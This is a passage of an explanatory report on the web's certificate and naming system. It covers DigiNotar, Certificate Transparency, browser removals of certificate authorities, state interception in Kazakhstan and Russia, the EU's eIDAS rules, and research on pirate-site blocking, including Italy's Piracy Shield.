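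The delay had a practical justification. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, CIO reported, and many of them identified computers that exchanged data automatically. The vehicle registration agency could not change its certificates until the police, insurers and every other organisation connected to it were ready to switch at the same time. DigiD, the login for tax returns and other public services, moved to another supplier. Banks, the railways and Schiphol airport were not disrupted. Most government websites nearly went offline, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), and officials advised citizens to go back to pen and paper. Fox-IT found no evidence that anyone had misused government certificates. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, attributes the scale of the trouble to poor oversight, little awareness of the risk,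 and the lack of a plan for handling a breach.

OPTA, the Dutch regulator with legal authority over DigiNotar's electronic signatures, ended the company's registration on 14 September. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. By then the browser makers, who had no legal authority over the company, had made its website certificates worthless.

### Certificate Transparency

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since 2018.

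1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period, usually a day.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.
4. The visitor's browser checks for valid timestamps from at least two or three logs, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and refuses the connection if they are missing.
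5. Monitoring services read the new entries and alert domain owners to any certificate in their name.

A log uses hashes to guard against tampering by its own operator. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the underlying data changes. The operator computes a hash of every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one top hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the top hash, and outsiders could detect this because they have already recorded the original. The operator can prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one by supplying only about 30 hashes, because each level of pairing halves the number and a billion halved 30 times is roughly one.

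Transparency addresses the problem that defeated Fox-IT, because the record no longer sits on a machine that the intruder controls. Someone who breaks into a CA today can still make it sign a certificate for google.com, but browsers that enforce the rule will reject the certificate unless it carries the timestamps, and getting them reveals the forgery to Google. The defence is weaker for a small website that has nobody watching the logs. The volume also makes watching harder. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites a count of 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026. Even an owner who watches the logs learns of a false certificate only after a CA has agreed to issue it.

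The logs also have few operators. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found that every valid certificate it collected appeared in two to four logs. Google's logs held 73% of the certificates, Cloudflare's about two thirds and DigiCert's about half. Google also decides which logs Chrome recognises.

### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation has never worked well, because many browsers accept a certificate when they cannot reach the server that reports whether it has been revoked. Shorter lifetimes provide a fallback, since a bad certificate eventually expires even if the browser does not receive notice of the revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on common rules, adopted a timetable for shortening them. The previous limit was 398 days. According to Encryption Consulting, the maximum falls to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days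 from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

The new limits would have done little against the DigiNotar attack. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired in late August, a few days before DigiNotar revoked the real one, and the intruder had made others to fall back on. A better argument for the limits is that they will force websites to automate renewal, since nobody wants to replace certificates by hand eight times a year. A site that renews automatically can also change CAs quickly, which the Dutch vehicle agency needed to do in 2011 and could not.

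### Removal becomes routine

The logs gave browser makers a gentler way to remove a CA than rejecting all its certificates at once. A browser can keep trusting certificates whose log timestamps predate a cut-off and reject later ones, which gives customers until their next renewal to find another supplier. The CA cannot evade the cut-off by backdating a certificate, because the log provides the timestamp. The Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated algorithm, which was one of the reasons browser makers dropped it in 2016.

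Symantec was a much bigger certificate authority than DigiNotar. In January 2017 a researcher searching the certificate logs found certificates that Symantec should never have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates, although Symantec insisted that only 127 were faulty. The browser makers withdrew trust in stages, and Chrome finished doing so in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) shows DigiCert's share of websites rising from 2.2% to 14.8% during 2017.

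Later removals have followed less dramatic failures. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust in November 2024 after years of broken rules and late revocations. Entrust arranged to resell another CA's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary after the end of July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) accuses both companies of repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, but does not allege that either had let an attacker obtain a certificate. It tells website owners to check their certificates for the name of Taiwan's cabinet, so the decision also affected government sites.

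Browsers may be justified in removing a CA that has harmed nobody. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post by a practitioner who has helped several leading CAs win browsers' trust, argues that incident reports are almost the only way to see how a CA operates, and that a CA that keeps repeating small errors has shown it does not learn from them. DigiNotar supports this argument, because outsiders saw its poor security only after the damage was done.

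Google's test is harder to defend as equal treatment. A CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) measures that value mainly by how much people use the CA's certificates, so a small CA has less value than a large one to offset the same fault.

### Firmaprofesional misses a deadline

Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, lost its place in 2026 over a rule about how its certificates were structured. Many CAs had used one root for several purposes, such as identifying websites, signing documents and logging people in. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* says a shared root is complicated to manage because these uses have competing requirements. From 15 June 2026, Chrome required every intermediate certificate under a root in its store to be limited to identifying web servers, with an allowance for older ones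 that also identified the visitor's computer. If Chrome's team found a violation, it would set a cut-off 90 days later.

The company had plenty of notice. By its own account, Firmaprofesional (2026) received a draft of the rule in November 2024 and did not comment. In March 2025 it confirmed that it understood the policy and intended to comply. Chrome's team asked about its progress in May and sent another draft in October, but got no answer either time. In February 2026 Firmaprofesional confirmed again that it would comply, but it then missed the deadline.

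On 10 July, Chrome's team told Firmaprofesional that six of its intermediate certificates broke the rule, and Firmaprofesional found a seventh. They were used for purposes such as electronic signatures, smart-card logins and official timestamps, and none had ever issued a certificate for a website. Chrome announced that it would not trust the company's website certificates if they were logged after 30 September. Firmaprofesional chose not to seek an exemption or offer a replacement root, and said it would ask browser makers to remove the old root on 19 October. It said it had already been planning to move to separate roots but had never tied the plan to Chrome's date.

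Firmaprofesional began issuing website certificates through DigiCert's platform, with little disruption to customers, and had moved every type it sold by the end of August. It issued the last website certificate from its own system on 6 August, to the provincial government of Toledo. Another 948 existing certificates could stay in use until they expired.

On the public tracker where CAs report such incidents, a critic replied that this was too lenient. Firmaprofesional had stopped issuing website certificates under the old root, but the seven offending certificates were still valid, and the critic asked whether Chrome's phase-out was a penalty for breaking the rule or permission to keep breaking it. The company answered that it was reviewing the point. Revoking the certificates immediately would have interrupted signature and login services unrelated to Chrome, which illustrates fairly well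 why Chrome wants separate roots.

The sanction followed nineteen months of warnings, so it is difficult to call unfair, but its effect on the market is less welcome. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish company, still sells website certificates, but an American CA now issues them. Izenpe, from the Basque Country, had already moved to an outside provider during a similar phase-out in 2025. Large CAs have to comply too. DigiCert (2026) tells customers about old roots that Chrome and Firefox removed in April, intermediates that it had to revoke in May and a change of roots planned for November. Much of this work is needed to meet Chrome's requirements, which include a limit of two roots per CA from September 2027. DigiCert can spread that work over far more customers than Firmaprofesional could.

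### Who gave browser makers this power?

Nobody formally gave browser makers power over certificate authorities (CAs). They had to decide which CAs their own software would trust, and those decisions became a form of regulation because websites cannot do without browsers. Commenting on Mozilla's announcement in 2011, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and punishing thousands of innocent customers. He wanted outsiders to decide such cases, with another CA running DigiNotar in the meantime. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla engineer, replied that a new manager could not recall an unknown number of false certificates. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser.

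The first part of the reply is convincing. The second was reasonable for Firefox in 2011 but is much less reasonable for Chrome, which had about 67% of the browser market in mid-2025 according to Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis*. Although a user can change browsers, an online shop cannot ask two thirds of its customers to switch. A CA whose certificates fail in Chrome therefore has almost nothing to sell to public websites, even if every other browser still accepts them. Google points out that companies can override a removal by installing the CA's root on their own computers, but this helps only with sites that their own staff use.

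Browser makers can also answer that they consult CAs. Chrome's team sent them its draft rules three months before adopting the rules in February 2025. Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025) records that 19 CAs sent 98 comments, which led to changes and a second round of consultation. Objections also led Chrome to relax an earlier proposal to retire roots after seven years. Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* to an earlier meeting of the CA/Browser Forum reported that 86% of CAs used their roots for longer than that, and Chrome promised to adjust the proposal. The limit is now 15 years. Much of the process is public, since CAs have to publish their incident reports and anyone can question them, as happened with Firmaprofesional.

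Consultation still leaves the final decision with the browser maker. Chrome's policy reserves it to Google's "sole discretion", and a removed CA cannot appeal to an independent panel, as people harmed by ICANN now can. The CAs that Chrome consults are the businesses it regulates, and they do not represent the websites and users who are also affected. Google has a commercial interest too, because it runs its own CA. Customers of the CAs it removed seem to have gone largely to DigiCert and Sectigo, so there is little sign that Google has used removals to win business, but outsiders have to trust Google not to do so. Public regulators, however, did poorly in the best-known case. OPTA acted two weeks after the browser makers, and the Dutch government spent the first days asking browser makers for exceptions.

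### A few authorities serve most websites

Browsers can credibly threaten to remove a CA only if websites can manage without it. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) found only 45 CAs in use among the websites it measured, and seven served 98% of the sites. Six of the seven are American: Let's Encrypt, DigiCert, Sectigo, Google, Amazon and GoDaddy. The seventh, GlobalSign, is Belgian and has a Japanese owner.

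More recent figures depend on what one counts. W3Techs counts websites, while TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) ranks CAs by the number of certificates they issue.

| Certificate authority | Share of websites, 11 November 2026 (W3Techs) | Share of certificates issued, 28 days to 19 June 2026 (TechnologyChecker) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| GlobalSign | 22.1% | not in the top nine |
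| Google | not listed | 13.5% |
| Sectigo | 4.6% | 11.2% |
| Amazon | not listed | 9.2% |
| GoDaddy | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| DigiCert | 1.6% | 3.5% |

GlobalSign's share of websites was under 4% at the start of 2023. Its later rise is more likely to come from how W3Techs counts certificates than from many site owners choosing GlobalSign, which was the Internet Society's interpretation. GlobalSign has signed one of Google's roots, so browsers can follow the chain from a Google certificate to either company, and W3Techs probably credits GlobalSign with Google's certificates. Something similar happened with Let's Encrypt, which IdenTrust had signed for in its early years. Between January 2024 and January 2025, W3Techs's figure for Let's Encrypt rose from 9.2% to 63.3% and its figure for IdenTrust fell from 55.3% to 0.1%, though the websites had not switched authorities.

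Counting visits changes the order again. Unmitigated Risk analysed Firefox's usage data for June 2025 and found Google first, DigiCert second and Let's Encrypt third. Let's Encrypt ranked lower because it serves many small sites, while the other two serve some of the busiest. A handful of companies dominate on all three measures.

*Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues) argued that the leading CAs had become "too big to fail". Symantec's removal shows that this claim was too strong, but the process took well over a year and another large CA had to take on its customers. Let's Encrypt would be harder to remove. Most of its users renew automatically, so many could switch by changing a few settings, but the remaining CAs would have to start serving about two thirds of the world's websites within one renewal cycle, which by 2029 will last at most 47 days.

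## When governments build or impose their own names and certificates

Browser makers choose which certificate authorities come with their software, but people can add others on their own devices. Employers do this on office computers to inspect staff connections. A government that persuades a whole population to add its authority gains the same power that DigiNotar's intruder stole. It can make a certificate for any website, and those people's browsers will accept it.

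### Kazakhstan tells the public to install a certificate

In November 2015 Kazakhstan changed its communications law to make internet providers use a state certificate on traffic crossing the border, and it asked Mozilla to add a state certificate authority to its root store. Several organisations sued and the government dropped the plan. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared interception. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) describes this history and measures what the government did next.

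In July 2019 providers began telling customers to install a government root certificate on every phone, tablet and computer, supposedly for security. Interception then worked like this:

1. A user opened facebook.com. The first message of an encrypted connection normally shows the site's name in the clear, and equipment inside the network of Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, watched for certain names.
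2. When it saw one, the equipment answered in the site's place, using a certificate it had just generated under the government's root.
3. A browser with that root installed accepted the certificate and showed the usual padlock.
4. The equipment opened a second encrypted connection to the real site and relayed the data, which it could read on the way through.

Installing the root certificate was optional, but people without it lost access to most of the targeted sites. Those sites had instructed browsers to allow no exceptions, so users could not click past the warning. Certificate Transparency did not help either, because browsers do not require log timestamps for certificates from an authority the user has added by hand.

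The researchers had few machines inside the country, and only two of the 52 volunteer-hosted probes they used there received false certificates. They then found that the interception equipment reacted to traffic in both directions, which let them test from abroad. From North America, they contacted 6,736 web servers in Kazakhstan and requested facebook.com or google.com from each. None of these servers hosted either site, so a certificate under the government's root meant the connection had passed through the equipment. They received such a certificate for 459 servers (7%), and for 1,598 (24%) when they ran the same test from a machine inside Kazakhstan. These percentages are shares of the servers tested and do not measure how much of the country's traffic the government read.

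Of the world's 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered interception. Google owned 20 of them, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven, and Twitter was also on the list. Providers had told customers that the certificate protected them from fraud and hacking, but the list included no banks, so surveillance is the more likely purpose.

The system ran on and off for three weeks and stopped on 7 August. Two weeks later, Chrome and Firefox blocked the root even on devices whose owners had installed it, and Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) says Apple blocked it too. The blocks came too late to protect anyone that summer, but they made every installed copy useless in those browsers. Kazakhstan tried again with a new root in December 2020, and browser makers blocked it within two weeks.

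Browser makers can stop a government from reading traffic this way, but they cannot make the connection go through. *Kazakhstan* (2024), a study by the censorship measurement group OONI, found that the country's internet providers were still using false certificates in 2023 and 2024. OONI traced one certificate to 19 providers. The affected sites included news media, human rights groups and tools for evading censorship. A browser that rejects the false certificate shows an error instead of the site, so a government that only wants to block the site still succeeds.

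### Russia's national name system

Russia began with names, through a "sovereign internet" law that took effect in November 2019. Its supporters said the country had to be ready in case the United States cut it off. The law requires providers to install state equipment that filters and redirects traffic, and lets Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, take central control of the network in an emergency. Since 2021 providers have also had to use a national domain name system, which keeps its own copy of the data that resolvers normally get from the root and the registries.

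Because providers had no choice, Russia did not have to win users over, as commercial rival roots did. As long as the national copy matches ICANN's root, users notice no difference and the system has few drawbacks for Russia beyond the price of the equipment. If the two diverged, Russians and foreigners could reach different sites under the same name. The system also gives the state a new power at home. Mediazona points out that state resolvers can send anyone who looks up a name to a server the state chooses.

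Public evidence on how well isolation would work is limited. The government declared its first exercises in December 2019 a success but gave few details. In December 2024 Roskomnadzor tested isolation in Dagestan and neighbouring republics, and residents reported losing YouTube, WhatsApp, other foreign services and some Russian ones for up to a day. That test seems to have relied more on the filtering equipment than on domain names. In the worst known failure of Russian domain names, on 30 January 2024, much of .ru was unreachable for several hours because the domain's own Russian operators had published faulty DNSSEC signatures.

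Nobody had tried to remove Russia's domains when the law passed, and ICANN refused to do so when Ukraine asked in 2022. The national name system is a safeguard against a removal that has not happened, and in the meantime the government uses it for domestic control.

### Russia's own certificate authority

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the foreign certificate companies DigiCert and Sectigo revoked Russian organisations' certificates or refused them new ones, according to Böck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*. In March 2022 Russia's digital ministry launched a state certificate authority that issued free replacements. TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions* named Sberbank and VTB, two large banks, among its first users. Only two browsers, Yandex and Atom, accepted its certificates at the time. Chrome,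 Safari, Firefox and Edge still do not, unless the user installs the state's root certificate.

For four years hardly anyone used the state certificate authority. The banks found another foreign supplier, GlobalSign. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) examined about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates on 15 June 2026. Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates for about 74% of them, GlobalSign for 13.4%, and the state authority for 17 sites.

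Two days before that count, GlobalSign had started revoking the certificates of Russian companies. Early press reports estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were at risk. By November, foreign certificate authorities had revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 organisations, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026), and GlobalSign was preparing to revoke dozens more.

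Most reports, including those from IPinfo and CNews, say that new CA/Browser Forum rules forced GlobalSign to revoke certificates. Antipov, in *Нужно ли устанавливать сертификат Минцифры*, checked the forum's published requirements and found no ban on Russian sites. He describes the revocations as GlobalSign's own decision about how to comply with sanctions. Let's Encrypt's behaviour supports his finding that there is no such ban, since it still serves Russian sites that are not under sanctions. It refused a certificate for max.ru because a sanctioned organisation controls that domain. Linuxiac's *Let’s Encrypt Certificate Rules Now Include U.S. Sanctions Warranties* reports that Let's Encrypt changed its terms twice in summer 2026 and said that the second change, in July, did not affect whom it serves.

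Before turning to state certificates, the banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic certificate authority, which initially refused to revoke their certificates. HARICA argued that it only checks who controls a domain and was not competent to decide who falls under sanctions. In late July Greece's supervisor of certificate authorities appeared to confirm that the certificates had been revoked, and it referred the case to the country's financial sanctions unit. The banks then moved to TrustAsia, in China. By 3 August seven of them, including Sberbank and VTB, were using state certificates on their websites. It is unclear why they left TrustAsia so quickly. T-Bank hedged by moving its older address, tinkoff.ru, to a state certificate and leaving tbank.ru with Let's Encrypt.

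### What the state's root makes possible

The ministry now asks users of foreign browsers to install its root certificate, in a recommendation quoted by Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). The ministry is right that the certificate does not by itself expose anyone's traffic. But a device that trusts the root will accept certificates issued under it for Gmail as well as for a bank, and the Russian state also controls filtering equipment at internet providers. The state therefore has both the position on the network and the trusted root that Kazakhstan needed to intercept traffic.

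Phone apps can accept the root without their users doing anything, because an app can carry its own list of trusted authorities. Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026), in *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, unpacked 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store. They found the state's certificates in 399 of them (28.6%), often under identical file names, which suggests that developers had picked them up with shared software components. Popular apps were far more likely to include them. Among the 100 most downloaded, apps containing the certificates accounted for 81.4% of downloads. The researchers examined files and did not observe the apps running, so they cannot say how many would accept a state certificate, and they did not look for interception. In 130 of the 399, however, the app's settings explicitly added trusted authorities chosen by the developer.

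This leaves browser makers with much less influence than they had in Kazakhstan. Google can change Chrome but not Yandex Browser, and blocking a root in Chrome doesn't affect apps that keep their own list of trusted roots. Blocking Russia's state root would also do more harm, because Russians who have installed it may need it to reach a bank, while no website depended on Kazakhstan's. In August 2026 people could still install the Russian root and use it in the main foreign browsers.

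The government is making the arrangement permanent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет по паспорту. В России создают государственную систему цифрового доверия* that a law of 26 June 2026, in force from March 2027, will require some suppliers of encryption software to include the state's root certificates. The law will also let the government impose the same duty on Russian browsers and require certain sectors to use the state's certificates. Antipov also describes a draft decree that would make the certificates compulsory for public bodies and optional for businesses.

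### Did sanctions cause the split?

The idea of a state certificate authority predates the sanctions. *Root certificate stores in browsers. The main trusted centers of the Internet*, on prog.world, dates the ministry's work to at least 2016, although this looks like a second-hand account. *HTTPS Interception* (2025), a study of state surveillance in Russia, says that sanctions accelerated the authority's development, which also suggests that it had already begun.

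Sanctions do seem to explain why important sites began to use it. Free certificates and a cooperative domestic browser had attracted almost nobody in four years. Then seven banks switched within two months of GlobalSign's first revocations, after trying suppliers in Greece and China. The new law may have added some pressure, since it dates from the same weeks, but the banks' attempts to find another foreign supplier suggest that they would have stayed with one if it had kept them. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* argued in 2022 that foreign withdrawals would strengthen the Kremlin's control of the Russian internet. That was premature, partly because the companies that withdrew that year had only a small share of the Russian market, but it looks much more accurate for the banks in 2026.

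Most of the harm has fallen on businesses and their customers. Bank websites stopped opening in the browsers most people use. *Russian Trusted Root CA*, a technical guide, adds that card payments on unrelated shopping sites failed too, presumably because the buyer's bank has to confirm many of them on its own page. CNews' *Кошельку будет очень больно* (2026) predicts that companies will spend heavily on preparing their systems for state certificates, without which some tax services no longer open. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reports an estimate of 10 to 50 million roubles and up to six months' work for a large corporation, but the estimate comes from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has good reason to exaggerate the damage.

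The split is still small. Most .ru sites in IPinfo's sample used Let's Encrypt, an American organisation, so Russia remains exposed to a much larger cut-off than the one GlobalSign made. If Let's Encrypt had to stop serving Russia altogether, the state authority would be the obvious replacement, and millions more people would have a reason to install its root certificate.

### The EU tries to write the browsers' list

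The European Union tried to gain influence over certificates by law, without leaving the shared system. Since 2014 EU law has provided for qualified website certificates, which state the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. National supervisors approve the companies that issue them, but browser makers did not have to accept that approval and kept applying their own rules. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and signatures. Article 45 of the revision would require browsers to recognise qualified certificates and show visitors the identity in them.

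Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the near-final text in November 2023. They objected mainly that the law would widen the weakness DigiNotar had exposed. If browsers had to accept every authority that any of 27 governments approved, one government, or an intruder at one approved company, could impersonate sites and read traffic throughout the Union. The text also stopped browser makers from adding their own security requirements, possibly including Certificate Transparency, and restricted their freedom to remove an authority that misbehaved.

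The Commission replied that the certificates were meant to show people who runs a website, and that browser makers would keep control of encryption. When the law was adopted in 2024, the Commission said in a formal statement that Article 45 does not restrict how browsers set up encrypted connections or check the keys they use. Negotiators had also added a recital, part of the law's introduction, to similar effect.

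The final articles are less reassuring than the recital. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates, and nobody may impose mandatory requirements on those certificates beyond the ones in the regulation. A browser maker may take precautions against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and the certificate keeps its qualified status, the supervisor will ask the browser maker to lift the precautions. A court can use the recital to interpret these articles but not to override them, so the researchers did not get all the protection they wanted.

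Much therefore depends on how browsers implement the law, which has been in force since May 2024. The law gave the Commission a year to choose technical standards. ETSI, a European standards body, has described two designs. In one, a single certificate both secures the connection and identifies the site's owner, and its issuer must satisfy the browser makers as well as the supervisor. In the other, the site uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified certificate for identity, which the browser checks against the first. The second design is safer because someone who broke into a state-approved issuer could make a browser display the wrong owner but could not use the false certificate to read traffic.

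Using two certificates would also settle most of the argument over removals. Mozilla could have acted against DigiNotar even under the strictest reading of the new law, because it had evidence of a break-in. Chrome's cases against Entrust and Firmaprofesional rested on broken rules, with no known attack, so they would be much harder to describe as substantiated concerns about a breach. With two certificates, Chrome could stop relying on such a company for encryption and still display the identities it attests. The EU would then have gained only a line of text in the browser window from nearly three years of negotiation, but its citizens could still reach the same websites as everyone else.

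## Blocking pirate sites by domain name

Film studios and football leagues have been asking courts for more than a decade to keep people away from pirate websites. Many of the sites are abroad, where a local court cannot easily shut them down, so judges order internet companies at home to block them instead. The films usually remain available by some other route, and researchers have tracked what thousands of people did before and after a block, so site blocking is a good case for measuring leakage.

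### Where to block a name

A court can aim its order at several points between a user and a site.

- The registry can delete the site's name, which then stops working everywhere in the world. The court needs power over that registry, and the owner can register a new name under another top-level domain.
- An internet provider can make its resolver give no answer, or a false one. This affects only customers who use that resolver.
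- A public resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, can do the same for the people who use it instead of their provider's.
- A provider can also drop all traffic to the site's numeric address. The customer's choice of resolver then makes no difference, but every other site at that address disappears too.
- A content delivery network (CDN), whose servers pass a site's pages on to visitors, can refuse visitors from one country. This works only while the site uses that CDN.

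None of these measures deletes the pirated files. Users can look for a copy of the site under another name, go to a different pirate site, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere.

### One site, then 19, then 53

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied all three rounds with data from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing. The company supplied monthly figures on 24,620 people for 2014, but for the earlier rounds it released only averages for ten groups, sorted by how often their members had used the blocked sites.

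The blocks covered nearly the whole country, so there was no untouched group to serve as a control. The researchers instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. The heavy users had more to lose, so if the blocks changed behaviour, theirs should have changed most. In simplified form, the model for 2014 was:

log(expected visits) = personal baseline + b × after + c × (after × earlier use)

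Here "after" is 1 once the blocks are in place and 0 before, and "earlier use" is a person's average monthly visits to the blocked sites before the blocks. b measures changes that would have happened anyway, such as the growth of Netflix, and c measures the effect of the blocks. For visits to paid streaming services, c was 0.0104, so someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month made about 11% more visits to paid services than they would have without the blocks.

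The table shows the results for people who had used the blocked sites. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, while cyberlockers host the files.

| Round | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | down 80–95% | up at torrent sites, unclear at cyberlockers | up | no lasting change |
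| 2013, 19 sites | down 80–90% | down at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | up | up about 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | down 88% | down | unclear | up 7–12% |

The increases in legal viewing were real but small. Affected users averaged fewer than two and a half visits a month to paid services after the 2014 blocks, so a 7–12% increase meant one extra visit every four to six months.

The 2012 figures also leave it unclear how much of the heaviest users' piracy moved elsewhere. These users cut their monthly visits to the Pirate Bay from 231 to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. But a visit can include any number of downloads, so visit counts don't measure how much they pirated.

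### Why several blocks did more than one

Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of switching sites. Someone who loses access to one pirate site probably knows another, but someone who loses access to twenty has to find a new site, learn how it works and risk picking up malware, and may decide that Netflix is less trouble.

Fear is another possible explanation, since a long list of blocked sites might suggest that the authorities are getting serious. The researchers doubt it because visits to cyberlockers fell after the 2013 blocks but visits to torrent sites did not, and fear should have reduced both. Some of the blocked sites were collections of links to files on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find. However, this argument relies on the weakest part of the data. Heavy users were already visiting torrent sites more in the months before the 2013 blocks,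 and the researchers warn against treating those figures as evidence of a causal effect.

The study has other limits. It follows people for only three months after each round, so some may have found new pirate sites later. It does not cover film purchases or rentals, or the cost of the blocks. The 2013 result is also statistically fragile. If the blocks had no effect, the chance of an increase in legal viewing at least this large would be about 8% under the most conservative test. The researchers' programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, although they say the association had no control over the work.

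The comparison between rounds is the hardest part to trust, because the rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so a Pirate Bay user blocked that summer had a much less familiar legal alternative than a user blocked in late 2014. The later blocks also added to the earlier ones.

### Results from other countries

Studies elsewhere mostly support the explanation based on effort. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after providers there blocked the Pirate Bay. Aguiar, Peukert and Claussen (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tracked 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries when the authorities closed kino.to, a popular site of links to pirated video. Its users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites. News stories about the closure also led readers who had never used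 kino.to to visit piracy sites more, especially if the story named alternatives.

Blocking many sites has since worked in other countries too. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports research from the same two universities as the British study. Legal viewing rose by 8.1% and 3.1% after blocks in India in 2019 and 2020, and by 5.2% after blocks in Brazil in 2021. Visits to pirate sites that remained open also rose. A study by an independent team would be more reassuring. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes one, which found that blocking reduced internet traffic but only marginally increased television viewing.

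The main exception also comes from Brazil, where police shut down MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited piracy site, in 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* found that its users then visited other pirate streaming sites 20% more often, but also visited Netflix 6% more. Closing one site was enough to increase legal viewing, which suggests that the number of blocked sites matters less than the quality of those that remain.

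### Italy's 30-minute rule

Blocking a pirate stream of a live football match is useless once the match ends, so courts have very little time to act. To block streams faster, Italy uses Piracy Shield, a platform that AGCOM, the communications regulator, has run since early 2024. A copyright holder enters the domain names or IP addresses of pirate streams and uploads evidence. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block them, and neither AGCOM nor the providers check the request first.

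The system soon blocked legitimate services. In February 2024 a request listed an address belonging to Cloudflare, whose CDN serves a large part of the web, and more than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy. The platform had no procedure for lifting a block at the time. On the evening of 19 October 2024 a copyright holder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com, which Google Drive and YouTube rely on. Both services failed for several hours, and some users had trouble into the next day because resolvers had stored the false answer.

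AGCOM does not publish its list of blocks. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, uses a leaked copy, which the researchers checked against two public websites for looking up individual domain names or IP addresses. By June 2025 the list had covered 10,918 addresses and more than 42,000 names. The researchers searched DNS records for other sites that depended on the blocked entries and opened the ones that still responded. They found 510 sites with no connection to streaming, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Affected names had stayed blocked for about 320 days on average.

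Blocks on numeric addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 sites. Hosting companies put many customers on one address and reassign addresses when customers leave. Pirates move on quickly, so an old block often hits somebody new. One Portuguese hosting provider lost email contact with Italian customers and asked for a replacement address without knowing that Piracy Shield was the cause. The count is probably too low, since the researchers could see only part of the DNS and could not classify hundreds of the sites they opened. However, they worked from outside Italy, so they inferred most of the damage from the list rather than observing it on Italian connections.

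Sommese and colleagues also worry that an intruder able to submit requests to the platform could make Italian providers cut off a service the country depends on, within half an hour and without anyone reviewing the order.

It is less clear what Italy has gained. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes an early study that found some effect on traffic, while TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports limited change in piracy rates and rising losses. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that Elisa Giomi, one of AGCOM's own commissioners, publicly disputed the official figures in June 2026.

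### Spain blocks shared addresses

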